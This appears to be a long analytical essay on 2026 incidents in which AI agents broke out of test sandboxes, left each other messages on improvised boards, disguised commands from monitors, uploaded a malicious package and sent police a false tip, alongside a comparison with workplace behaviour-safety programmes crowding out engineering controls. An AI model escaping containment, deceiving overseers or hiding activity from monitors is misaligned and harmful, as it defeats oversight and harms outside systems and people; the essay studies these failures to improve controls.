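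METR and OpenAI differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised commands it was running, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, but if they are describing the same ones, some of the evidence a monitor would rely on was unreliable.

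### How training contributed

OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The weak sandbox probably made the training worse. OpenAI trained the research model during a period when agents could already use the package server to get online and leave each other messages. When OpenAI closed that message board in July, agents running this model built a new one within three days. The model seems to have learned from the weak sandbox to look for openings.

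After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. With Codex's harness and system prompt, agents' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

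These results are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what to look for. A hundredfold drop would be more than enough for the coding agent in the earlier example to do without its boundary. But that calculation treated each task separately, whereas these agents shared what they found. If one agent in 100 still looks for a way out, finds one and posts it on a message board, the other 99 can use it. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

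### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own logs. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April. It later reported a fourth incident.

The cause was the configuration error described earlier, which left Claude online in what its prompts called an offline simulation. The error resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests. Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise and attacked one company because its name matched a fictional one in the test. Claude had no boundary to break through in this case, and its basic techniques worked because the targets had weak protection.

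In the case Willison considers most concerning, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanners removed it about an hour later. To upload the package, Claude had to open an account with a real email provider, which should have been a strong hint that its instructions were wrong. A model trained to check such hints might have stopped.

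Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest case, and did so because of another company's incident rather than through its own monitoring.

### Incidents on ordinary websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact.

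In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the form, in which the model claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions were not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but they did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

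The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered these cases in late September and told the police in the week of its October report, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The harm was probably small, but a tip like this can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The agent was allowed to use the web, so a stronger sandbox might not have helped. An access limit could have let it read pages without submitting anything. When an agent does need to submit forms, the company has to rely on training to stop it from inventing a witness, because no list of rules will name every form that a model should leave alone.

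OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, weeks after describing its tighter network restrictions. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports that an agent in training used an overlooked channel to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI caught this and announced within a week that it was pausing reinforcement learning of its latest internal model.

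During UK AISI's security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, agents created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Glyn Moody reports in Techdirt that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. He writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

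### Which layers failed

| Incident | Trained behaviour | Boundary | Access | Detection | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope | Flaws in one shared server let them out | Shared credential at OpenAI, leaked user credentials at Hugging Face | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July, none for the break-in itself | Let the run continue on 27 June, stopped it within hours on 19 July |
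| Anthropic's security tests | Mixed: one model stopped once its target seemed real, another continued | Missing, through a configuration error | Targets had weak protection | About three months for the earliest case | Log review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude and the police tip | Model made a false statement | Not relevant, since web use was allowed | Agent could submit forms | About ten weeks | Told police roughly two weeks later |
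| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Agent used a channel it was not meant to have | One channel left open | Outside chatbot was reachable | Within days | Paused training |

In every incident in the table, an agent reached an outside system before anyone stopped it. Detection took days to months, and most of the harm was done by then, so monitoring was a poor substitute for the boundary. For the company with the coding agent, a three-month delay in detection could mean that the backups it needed had already expired.

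### Ordinary security failures or a limit of containment

Some security specialists see little here that is specific to AI. Alderson writes that everyone he knows in the field would have rejected OpenAI's sandbox design, and he thinks the obvious conclusion is to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet access at all. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could have broken out in much the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder also blames poor construction, though he has a commercial interest in that diagnosis because Coder sells development environments.

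The record supports much of this. Anthropic left internet access open by mistake, OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, and OpenAI staff let a run continue after an alert. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt its server without patching a flaw that had been publicly known for weeks.

But Ptacek wrote the day after OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI's later report describes several previously unknown flaws in the package server, including one that agents used after the rebuild. An agent that finds new flaws during routine work is harder to contain than most software, however well a company follows standard practice.

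Other researchers therefore doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a standard virtual machine often enough to remove "all doubt". The firm concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because too many of the machine's features can be attacked.

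In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier calls attempts at control futile and argues that policy should turn to defence. His view is hard to reconcile with the details of these incidents. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's security-test cases, and a ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip. A standard virtual machine failed against a specialised hacking model, but that doesn't show that a purpose-built boundary would fail against an ordinary coding agent.

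Green describes his post as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and his material supports parts of each position. He is scathing about OpenAI's response, but he also points to a danger that a better sandbox around each agent would not remove. The agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they left each other instructions in a shared store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green calls this "the two halves of a worm" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next). One half is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. Personal assistants that share email and documents would create the same conditions. Green says nobody has yet seen such an attack outside research.

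His argument applies to the coding agent too. If a company runs 50 copies, each in a good sandbox, but lets them all read and write the same list of support tickets, an instruction planted in one ticket could spread to all of them. The company could restrict who writes to the list, but the agents need it to do their work. Training them to treat tickets as information rather than commands would address this risk, which isolation alone does not.

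Some of the dispute is about language. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it makes software sound human and obscures more important issues. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gives a relatively mundane explanation for the talk of swarms. Both may well be right, but a program that breaks into another company still has to be stopped.

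The more important disagreement is about what will happen once companies fix their obvious mistakes. If the 2026 incidents were ordinary security failures, such incidents should become rare even as models improve. The failure on 20 September is weak evidence against that view, since OpenAI had already tightened its network. But it is also consistent with that view, because leaving a channel open is an ordinary mistake and OpenAI found it quickly this time.

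### What case reports leave out

An incident becomes public only after several safeguards have failed. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and the sandbox holds, usually nobody reports it. Public incidents therefore can't show which safeguard fails most often, and they make every safeguard look less reliable than it is.

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. It found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because it counts only the cases Anthropic found, and many of the other runs may never have offered a chance to attack a real system. For the OpenAI agents, METR gives only a rough total of tens of thousands. Green notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites, so the known cases are probably incomplete.

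Most of the cases come from training or testing, where developers had switched safeguards off or set tasks that invite hacking. SC Media warns that the OpenAI test did not represent a typical company's use of agents. The cases are good evidence of what these models can do and of how companies respond, but weak evidence of how often coding agents misbehave in normal use.

Outside investigators had limited access. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from the team's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Alderson's main complaint is about scope, because the team could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents,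 which it says are often unreliable. It took no payment, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

Most of what is known comes from the companies. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that their explanations are plausible and their openness is commendable, but that the public can't verify the explanations or know what the companies left out. The accounts have also changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several revisions, including OpenAI's later statement that Astra was not involved. Dubach reasonably treats dated corrections as a sign of honest reporting. OpenAI's technical report adds that another model in Astra's family took part in the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

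According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, establish which safeguards were active and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months for a single incident.

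## Whether workplace behaviour programmes reduce spending on engineering controls

Several of the 2026 incidents involved weak basic controls, such as a credential that many agents shared or an internet connection left open by mistake. Companies neglect such protections for many reasons. One may be that a company working on people's behaviour becomes less willing to pay for physical protection, as critics of behaviour-based safety have long suspected. Economists call this kind of effect crowding out.

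The claim is that an organisation with a behavioural programme installs fewer engineered protections than it would have without one. This is separate from whether the programme prevents injuries, since a programme might reduce injuries and still take the place of guardrails that would have reduced them further.

### What would prove it

Suppose a logistics company starts an observation programme at 20 of its 40 warehouses and records what each warehouse spends on guardrails, machine guards and other engineering controls. The averages might look like this:

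| Warehouses | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | $200,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Without it | $200,000 | $160,000 | −$40,000 |

Warehouses with the programme cut their spending by $50,000, as the first row shows, but the other warehouses cut theirs by $40,000 in the same year, perhaps because the company had already fixed its worst hazards. The best estimate of the programme's own effect is a cut of $10,000, which holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The company could make this more likely by drawing lots to decide which warehouses start first.

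A company can also spend less on engineering controls and protect its workers better. For example, putting an air-conditioning unit on the ground costs less than putting it on the roof and adding guardrails, and it is safer for technicians. Researchers would therefore need to count the controls installed and the hazards that remain, as well as the money spent.

Such counts are practical. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, a study of safety coordination in construction, classified the measures that coordinators prompted according to their level in the hierarchy. It lists 98 engineering measures, including 21 safety railings, and its administrative measures include 44 safety meetings. The study was sometimes generous in what it classed as engineering, since the 98 include procedures for crane work. Safety coordination isn't a behavioural programme, so these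 counts don't test whether such programmes crowd out engineering controls, but the same method could be used to compare sites with and without one.

No known study has compared spending on engineering controls at similar sites with and without a behavioural programme. The large review by Dyreborg and colleagues assessed effects on accidents, from which we can't tell what a company would have built without a programme. The claim that these programmes crowd out spending on engineering controls is based on plausible mechanisms, testimony from people with a stake in the dispute, and evidence from other settings.

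### Heinrich and the blame for accidents

Managers who think workers cause most accidents will naturally try to correct the workers. That belief owes a lot to Heinrich's work in the 1930s, which attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2% to unpreventable causes. According to Frederick and Lessin (2008), two American union safety specialists, different behavioural programmes later claimed that unsafe acts cause from 80% to 96% of injuries and illnesses at work.

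The fullest critique of Heinrich's work is *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011), by a safety engineer. In the late 1920s, Heinrich took 12,000 cases from closed insurance claims and another 63,000 from plant owners' records. Nobody has been able to find his files, so nobody can check how he classified the cases. Manuele adds that insurance claims rarely recorded causes.

The more serious problem is that Heinrich's method attributed each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both. Suppose a technician steps over a painted line and falls through a skylight that has no grille. The technician broke a rule and the owner failed to guard the skylight, but the method would count only one of these causes.

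Other researchers got very different results when they allowed an accident to involve both an unsafe act and a hazardous condition. In a Pennsylvania study of 91,773 injuries from 1953, hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of the non-fatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%. Most of the accidents involved both, so a figure of 88% for unsafe acts doesn't mean that only 10% of accidents would respond to a physical change.

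Heinrich also advised looking no further than the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause" when choosing a remedy, and that cause was usually something a worker had done. Manuele thinks this is how Heinrich's theory about causes came to affect what companies do. Retraining one worker or reposting a procedure is easier for a manager than correcting a fault in the system, and Heinrich's figures seemed to justify the easier response.

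Manuele describes a death that fits this pattern. A company produced a highly toxic, colourless, odourless gas, and the system for detecting it and sounding an alarm had been deteriorating for years. An internal auditor recommended a better system. Management decided against it, cut the maintenance staff by a third, and introduced a procedure requiring employees to test for gas before entering the area. Supervisors let employees skip the test. When the detectors and alarms failed, an employee walked in without testing and died.

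In this case an administrative control replaced an engineering one. But Manuele mentions no behavioural programme at the company, which was cutting costs anyway. The case shows that a rule can serve as a cheap alternative to equipment, but it doesn't show that a belief about unsafe acts caused the choice.

Manuele's own position has a weakness similar to Heinrich's. He endorses a rule associated with the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of problems come from the system and 15% from the worker, and says he reached a comparable conclusion after reading more than 1,700 investigation reports. Yet he also writes that about 80% of those reports had inadequate information on causes. His criticism of Heinrich's method is convincing without a rival percentage, because an accident with several causes can't be divided into shares for the system and the worker.

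Even some leading sellers of behavioural programmes have abandoned the figures. Krause, for example, wrote in his first book in 1990 that behaviour caused 80% to 90% of incidents, but Manuele quotes him writing in 2005 that the division between behaviour and equipment "is not useful, and in fact can be harmful". Safety+Health's *Consultant changes tune on behavior-based safety* reports that he later preferred not to use the term "behavior-based safety", partly because unions opposed it and partly because he had come to think that safety depends on leadership and culture.

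Some managers who attribute most accidents to behaviour still see a need for engineering controls. In *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins quotes a general manager of DuPont Australia, whose parent company has one of the best-known behavioural programmes. The manager attributed 95% of accidents to people's acts and complained that governments and unions focus on equipment. But he also said that a company does the technical work before it turns to behaviour. A company that followed that order would not be cutting its engineering, though it might stop looking for further improvements too early.

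### Budgets, injury figures and the price of training

A behavioural programme might also reduce spending on engineering controls by taking money from the same budget. If a site has $300,000 a year for safety and the programme costs $100,000, only $200,000 remains for everything else.

Workers' time may be the largest cost. Frederick and Lessin quote one seller's promise that observing and measuring take less than five minutes a day. If 200 workers each spent the full five minutes on 240 days a year, that would take 4,000 hours, or $160,000 at $40 an hour. But the company may never see this as a choice between observers and guardrails, because workers' hours are usually an operating cost, while a guardrail may come out of a separate budget for buildings and equipment. The two are most likely to compete for money where one manager controls a single safety budget, but they could compete for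 safety staff's attention anywhere.

Training also tends to look cheaper than construction, at least in the first year. A company without a programme faces the same price difference, so that alone isn't crowding out. But a programme can widen the difference, because a company that has already trained observers can add another act to their checklist at almost no cost.

Hopkins gives an example of how this could happen. A worker carrying tools in both hands falls on a staircase steeper than a building code would allow in a house. Keeping a hand free for the rail would have meant a second trip, and his supervisor wanted the job done quickly. An observation programme would encourage people to hold the rail. The company could also rebuild the stairs, but with observers already in place, managers may think encouragement is enough and never ask what new stairs would cost.

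Observers also notice some hazards much more than others. The method only works for acts that are frequent and easy to see, such as wearing ear protection. Hopkins points out that it misses rare shortcuts, like reaching into a jammed machine to restart production, and mistakes that only an expert would recognise. Before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, workers were trying to restart a pump, and not even the plant manager realised this was dangerous. If managers use observation data to decide what to fix, they will spend little on hazards like these.

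Better injury figures could have a similar effect by making further protection seem less urgent. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded from this that preventing small accidents prevents serious ones in proportion. A manager who believes this may treat fewer cut fingers as evidence that explosions have become less likely too.

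Manuele doubts that Heinrich ever had data to support the ratio. Heinrich's first edition attributed all 330 accidents to the same cause. His third described them as accidents of the same kind involving the same person, and he did not explain the change. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Under the ratio, he would have ten chances in eleven of not being hurt.

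US insurance data also suggest that serious injuries decline less than minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Rising medical costs might explain some of this difference by moving claims into higher bands, and the data cover all employers, whether or not they had behavioural programmes. Still, a manager who looks only at total injuries could easily overestimate how much the serious risks have declined.

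The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is the usual example. Loud (2016), in *Major Risk*, reports that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury before it exploded in 2010, and that executives were on board that day to congratulate the crew on its safety record. Transocean, which operated the rig, used behavioural programmes called THINK and START. Human Factors 101's *Behavioural safety* describes the disaster as confirmation that such programmes favour personal safety to the detriment of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

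The disaster is good evidence that a low injury rate can coexist with a catastrophic hazard. It is weaker evidence that the programmes reduced spending on engineering controls, because nobody knows whether the companies would have spent more on preventing blowouts without them. Human Factors 101 quotes US accident investigators as saying that the programmes aimed to correct unsafe conditions as well as unsafe acts.

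Low reported injury rates can also reduce outside pressure on employers. Around 2000, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) planned to inspect, without notice, employers whose reported injury rates were above a set level. Multinational Monitor, the magazine that carried Frederick and Lessin's essay, explained that employers below that level were unlikely to be inspected unless someone complained or there was a very serious accident. A programme that discouraged people from reporting injuries could therefore help a company avoid an inspector who might have ordered it to install a machine guard.

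### What the critics' evidence is worth

Union officials have been the most direct in accusing behavioural programmes of displacing engineering controls. Frederick and Lessin called the programmes incompatible with efforts to remove hazards and said that their designers meant them as an alternative. Labor Notes' *Confronting Blame-the-Worker Safety Programs* (2010) argues that having workers observe each other draws attention away from hazards and discourages people from reporting them. Less reporting would matter a lot for spending, since managers won't pay to fix hazards they don't know about.

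According to Church and a co-author, James Howe's union, the United Auto Workers, believed that behavioural programmes reduce workers' participation and create conflict instead of improving the process. Howe, Frederick and Lessin also said that investigations over many years had traced most, if not all, deaths and disabling injuries to unsafe conditions, poor design or missing safeguards. This claim is about the causes of accidents and doesn't show that the programmes reduced spending on safeguards.

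In an anecdote from Frederick and Lessin, graduate students at a conference presented a project that used behavioural methods to get factory workers to wear ear plugs. Someone asked whether engineers had first checked that the plant had installed all practicable noise controls, and the students couldn't answer. OSHA requires employers to reduce the noise itself where feasible before relying on ear plugs. This suggests that the researchers hadn't considered the question, but the plant's managers might have dealt with the noise years earlier.

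Union staff see many workplaces and hear about hazards that managers ignore, so their accounts deserve some weight. But they were campaigning against these programmes and had little reason to collect examples of companies that adopted one and kept installing machine guards. Their accounts are good grounds for investigating whether the programmes reduce spending on engineering controls, but can't show how often this happens.

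Hopkins writes that a focus on behaviour "can lead to the abandonment of any commitment to the hierarchy of controls". His footnote for this cites only Lessin, so the union account and the academic one should be counted as a single piece of evidence. Hopkins also says that a company can in principle focus on behaviour and remain committed to the hierarchy of controls, and that the best companies do.

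*Behavior change versus culture change* (DeJoy, 2005) compares programmes that work on individual acts with those that work on an organisation's culture. DeJoy argues that the two are essentially complementary and proposes combining them. His argument is about how to design a good programme, and it doesn't establish whether the programmes companies actually buy affect their engineering budgets.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has warned employers about this risk. Its guidance, *Behavioural safety approaches (behaviour modification)*, tells them not to "get carried away and lose focus on other aspects of safety". It also advises them not to start a behavioural programme unless they are confident that their workplace is already safe. HSE presumably had some reason for the warning, but it gives no figures on how often companies lose focus.

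In *Behavioral Safety* (EHS Today, 2002), Michael Topf, whose company sells behavioural training, begins by stating that companies have adopted some programmes at the expense of engineering controls. He also reports Manuele's view that such programmes take resources away from real needs. Because Topf was defending behavioural methods, his admission is more persuasive than the same statement from a union. But he was also promoting his own "holistic" version over his competitors' simpler ones, which gave him a commercial reason to criticise theirs, and he gives no data.

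### Hospitals' responses to accidents

Hospitals provide better data on what organisations choose after something goes wrong. Many US hospitals investigate serious events with a root cause analysis, in which a team identifies what contributed to the event and proposes remedies. *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, by Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, examined 302 of these analyses, conducted at a 750-bed academic hospital between 2001 and 2008. Teams proposed remedies in 106 of them.

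| Proposed remedy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Change to a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reminder of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| New or changed policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6% |
| All others | 100 | 20.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the total as 731, but the percentages match the 499 in this table.) Training was the most common single remedy but made up only a fifth of the total, although people sometimes cite the study as showing that hospitals mostly recommend it. The stronger finding is that physical and computer changes together made up less than a tenth.

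In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The review team concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written, blamed human error, and proposed reminding staff of the policy. The hospital had 25 cases of objects left in patients over the eight years studied. Kellogg and colleagues think such events recurred because the remedies were weak. This is plausible, but they did not compare the hospital with one that chose stronger remedies.

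Other hospital studies have similar findings. A scoping review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, classed fewer than 7% of recommendations as strong or aimed at the wider system. In Hong Kong's public hospitals, *Our first review* found that when investigators blamed staff behaviour, they generally proposed discussing the incident at a meeting, re-educating the staff involved or raising awareness with one-off training. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* covers four teams that looked for hazards before anyone was hurt. Of the 42 controls they proposed, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

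Such counts depend on how researchers classify each measure. The last study classed a trolley that keeps equipment for treating sepsis within easy reach as an administrative measure, although it changes the physical surroundings. Counts of proposals also do not include their cost, and rebuilding one operating theatre may cost more than a hundred training sessions.

The hospital studies support part of the crowding-out argument by showing that organisations often choose remedies aimed at people even when they set out to look for deeper causes. But none of the studies compared hospitals with and without a behavioural programme, so they can't show that adopting one reduces the use of engineering controls. The effect may even be small, because if fewer than one proposal in ten would change equipment or surroundings anyway, a new programme has little engineering to displace.

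The South African study *Noise risk assessments within the adequately controlled and reasonably practicable philosophies* found that most of the facilities it covered had not adequately controlled workers' exposure to noise. The companies relied heavily on administrative measures and hearing protection, and hadn't assessed which further controls were reasonably practicable. The study also says that engineering controls appear to be delayed because companies concentrate on simple, frequent and observable accidents. That would be similar to the crowding out critics describe, but the study cites another author for this explanation and didn't measure the effect itself.

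### Experiments on nudges and a carbon tax

The best causal evidence for crowding out comes from public policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people about two ways to reduce carbon emissions, a carbon tax and a nudge. A nudge changes how choices are presented but leaves every option open. This one would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out.

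Across six experiments, people who could also choose the nudge were less likely to support the tax. One experiment involved people who worked in policymaking, so the effect wasn't limited to members of the public who knew little about the subject. The researchers attribute the effect to the nudge giving people false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost. Consistent with this, support for the tax recovered when the researchers made it seem less costly and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve. People still supported the nudge after these changes.

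In these experiments, unlike in the workplace evidence, the researchers controlled who saw the cheaper option. A safety manager who has just bought an observation programme may feel similar relief at having dealt with falls, and so put off installing guardrails. The result also suggests that telling the manager how many falls the programme can realistically prevent could help avoid this delay.

But the experiments measured support for a policy, and a company's budget involves other pressures. People asked about a carbon tax expect to pay some of it themselves, whereas a safety manager doesn't pay for a guardrail personally and the law may require one. The experiments also involved a one-off choice between policies, while a company may run a programme for years and see its limits in that time. The experiments make crowding out in companies more believable, but they don't show how large it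 is.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), Nick Chater and Loewenstein extend the argument to behavioural policy in general. They distinguish measures that try to change individuals from measures that change the system they act in, such as taxes and regulation. They argue that behavioural researchers, including themselves, focused too much on individuals, achieved modest results and drew attention away from larger reforms. They add that companies opposed to regulation have deliberately encouraged this focus.

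In replies published with the article, some researchers objected that the two kinds of measure often support each other, so setting them against each other is misleading. Chater and Loewenstein answered that behavioural research should help build public support for changes to the system. Neither side had workplace data, but their disagreement resembles the one between unions and sellers of behavioural programmes.

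### How a programme could increase engineering

Defenders of behavioural programmes think the programmes can instead lead companies to make more engineering fixes. According to *Setting the Record Straight* (2015), people who run well-designed programmes often report that observing work makes employees more likely to spot hazards the company could remove or engineer out. An observer who sees five technicians in a week step over the painted line on a roof may discover that the line blocks the only route to a filter. The company can then move the filter or build a railing. The shipyard teams described earlier fixed problems they had found, though nobody compared the number of fixes with the number the yard would have made anyway.

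Behavioural methods can also make engineering controls more useful. Wirth and Sigurdsson (2008) accept that removing hazards comes first, but point out that behavioural safety can apply at any level of the hierarchy of controls where the control depends on people changing their behaviour. For example, if feedback gets nurses to use patient lifts, the hospital has a better reason to buy more of them.

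Some programmes are designed in ways that prevent these benefits. Hopkins quotes a manual that tells observers to keep behaviour separate from physical workplace conditions and warns that managers may resent observers who pursue those conditions. An observer who followed that advice would record the technician crossing the line and say nothing about the filter. By contrast, a programme at the mining company Xstrata Coal asks workers to look for hazards before each job and report them to a supervisor. Hopkins warns that this too can become a ritual if supervisors file the reports without acting on them.

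Incentives could also favour engineering. Frederick and Lessin suggest that when an employer proposes prizes for workers who report no injuries, the union should propose prizes for workers who identify serious hazards or ways to eliminate them. The company would then pay for information it needs to decide where to install engineering controls.

Companies that care about safety may invest more in both behavioural programmes and engineering, which makes ordinary comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose careful companies spend $300,000 a year on engineering and careless ones $100,000, and only the careful ones adopt a programme, which then reduces their engineering spending to $250,000. A survey would find that companies with a programme spend two and a half times as much on engineering as the others, even though the programme reduced their spending. Comparisons could also make a programme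 appear to reduce spending if companies adopt it because they have already decided to cut their engineering budgets.

Behaviour programmes probably reduce spending on engineering controls in some companies, since critics and at least one seller of the programmes say they have seen it happen and the mechanisms are believable. There is no good basis for saying it happens in most companies. A company that wants to avoid this can keep a separate budget for engineering and record, for each hazard its observers report, whether it changed the equipment or only spoke to the worker.

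## How AI developers divide effort between training and controls

An AI developer whose models behave well in tests may make the mistake of checking its sandboxes less often or postponing monitoring. The incidents of 2026 exposed weak controls at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have since explained what they fixed much more clearly than why the controls had been weak.

### What the developers changed

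Anthropic's main security effort began before it knew about the incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its models had become worth stealing, its staff were using far more agents, and new infrastructure kept appearing. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. As a result, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

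This work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of protection for them, the configuration of the test environment. In August it paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. It also asked outside testers to keep cyber evaluations off the internet unless a test needs access, and to check that each task has a solution. Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access, because that claim may be false.

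In a letter, US Representative Casar's office criticised Anthropic for not catching the incidents itself. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

OpenAI made its largest changes after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had monitored the uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also designed its new network controls so that a break-in at one service shouldn't open a way to the internet, as the break-in at the package server did.

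After another agent got online on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The boundary had failed again, but the response was much faster than in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert.

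Both companies also worked on training. In April, the same month as its security effort, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and returned those to use only after repairing them. To see what such flaws could do, it later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. At least in April, Anthropic's work on training did not displace its work on controls, and security work took priority over product features.

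### Whether trust in training weakened the controls

A late correction suggests earlier neglect, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the company with the coding agent leaves it with write access for a year and restricts the account only after the agent deletes real customers' records, the company may have trusted the model, assumed that somebody else had set the permissions, or had nobody free to set them. It would restrict the account after the accident in all three cases.

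Records from before an accident would be more useful:

| Possible cause | What earlier records might show |
|---|---|
| Trust in training | Staff skipped or delayed a control because the model had tested well |
| Trust in the sandbox | Staff rarely checked the sandbox, however the model had tested |
| Rapid growth | Unfinished security work piled up as the number of agents rose |
| Deadlines | Staff postponed controls shortly before launches |

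Alderson makes the most direct accusation. He suspects that people used to safeguards that work most of the time have applied the same standard to security. His main example is an Anthropic employee who called prompt injection largely solved in practice. He also reasonably infers from the new block on outbound traffic that Anthropic's clusters lacked good outbound firewalls before. But an optimistic remark about prompt injection doesn't explain why a firewall came late, and Alderson offers no evidence about spending or staff.

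The record of the failed tests suggests misplaced trust in the sandbox more than in the model. Anthropic relied on the configuration of the environment and OpenAI on isolation, and both had turned off the classifiers that protect their public products. Neither used the model's good behaviour as its main safeguard. Trust in the model could still have made checking the sandbox seem less urgent. The companies also wrote these accounts themselves, and it is easier to publicly blame rapid growth than to admit misplaced faith in their own product.

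The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another, much longer lapse, in which classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. This is good evidence that Anthropic neglected a control, but a filter can stay off because of an oversight as easily as because someone believes the model would refuse anyway.

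### What figures on effort can show

The 150 engineers were transferred temporarily, and Anthropic's account doesn't include a matching number for people who work on the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, not to its whole computing budget. To compare this with training, one would need to know how much OpenAI spends on making its models behave well.

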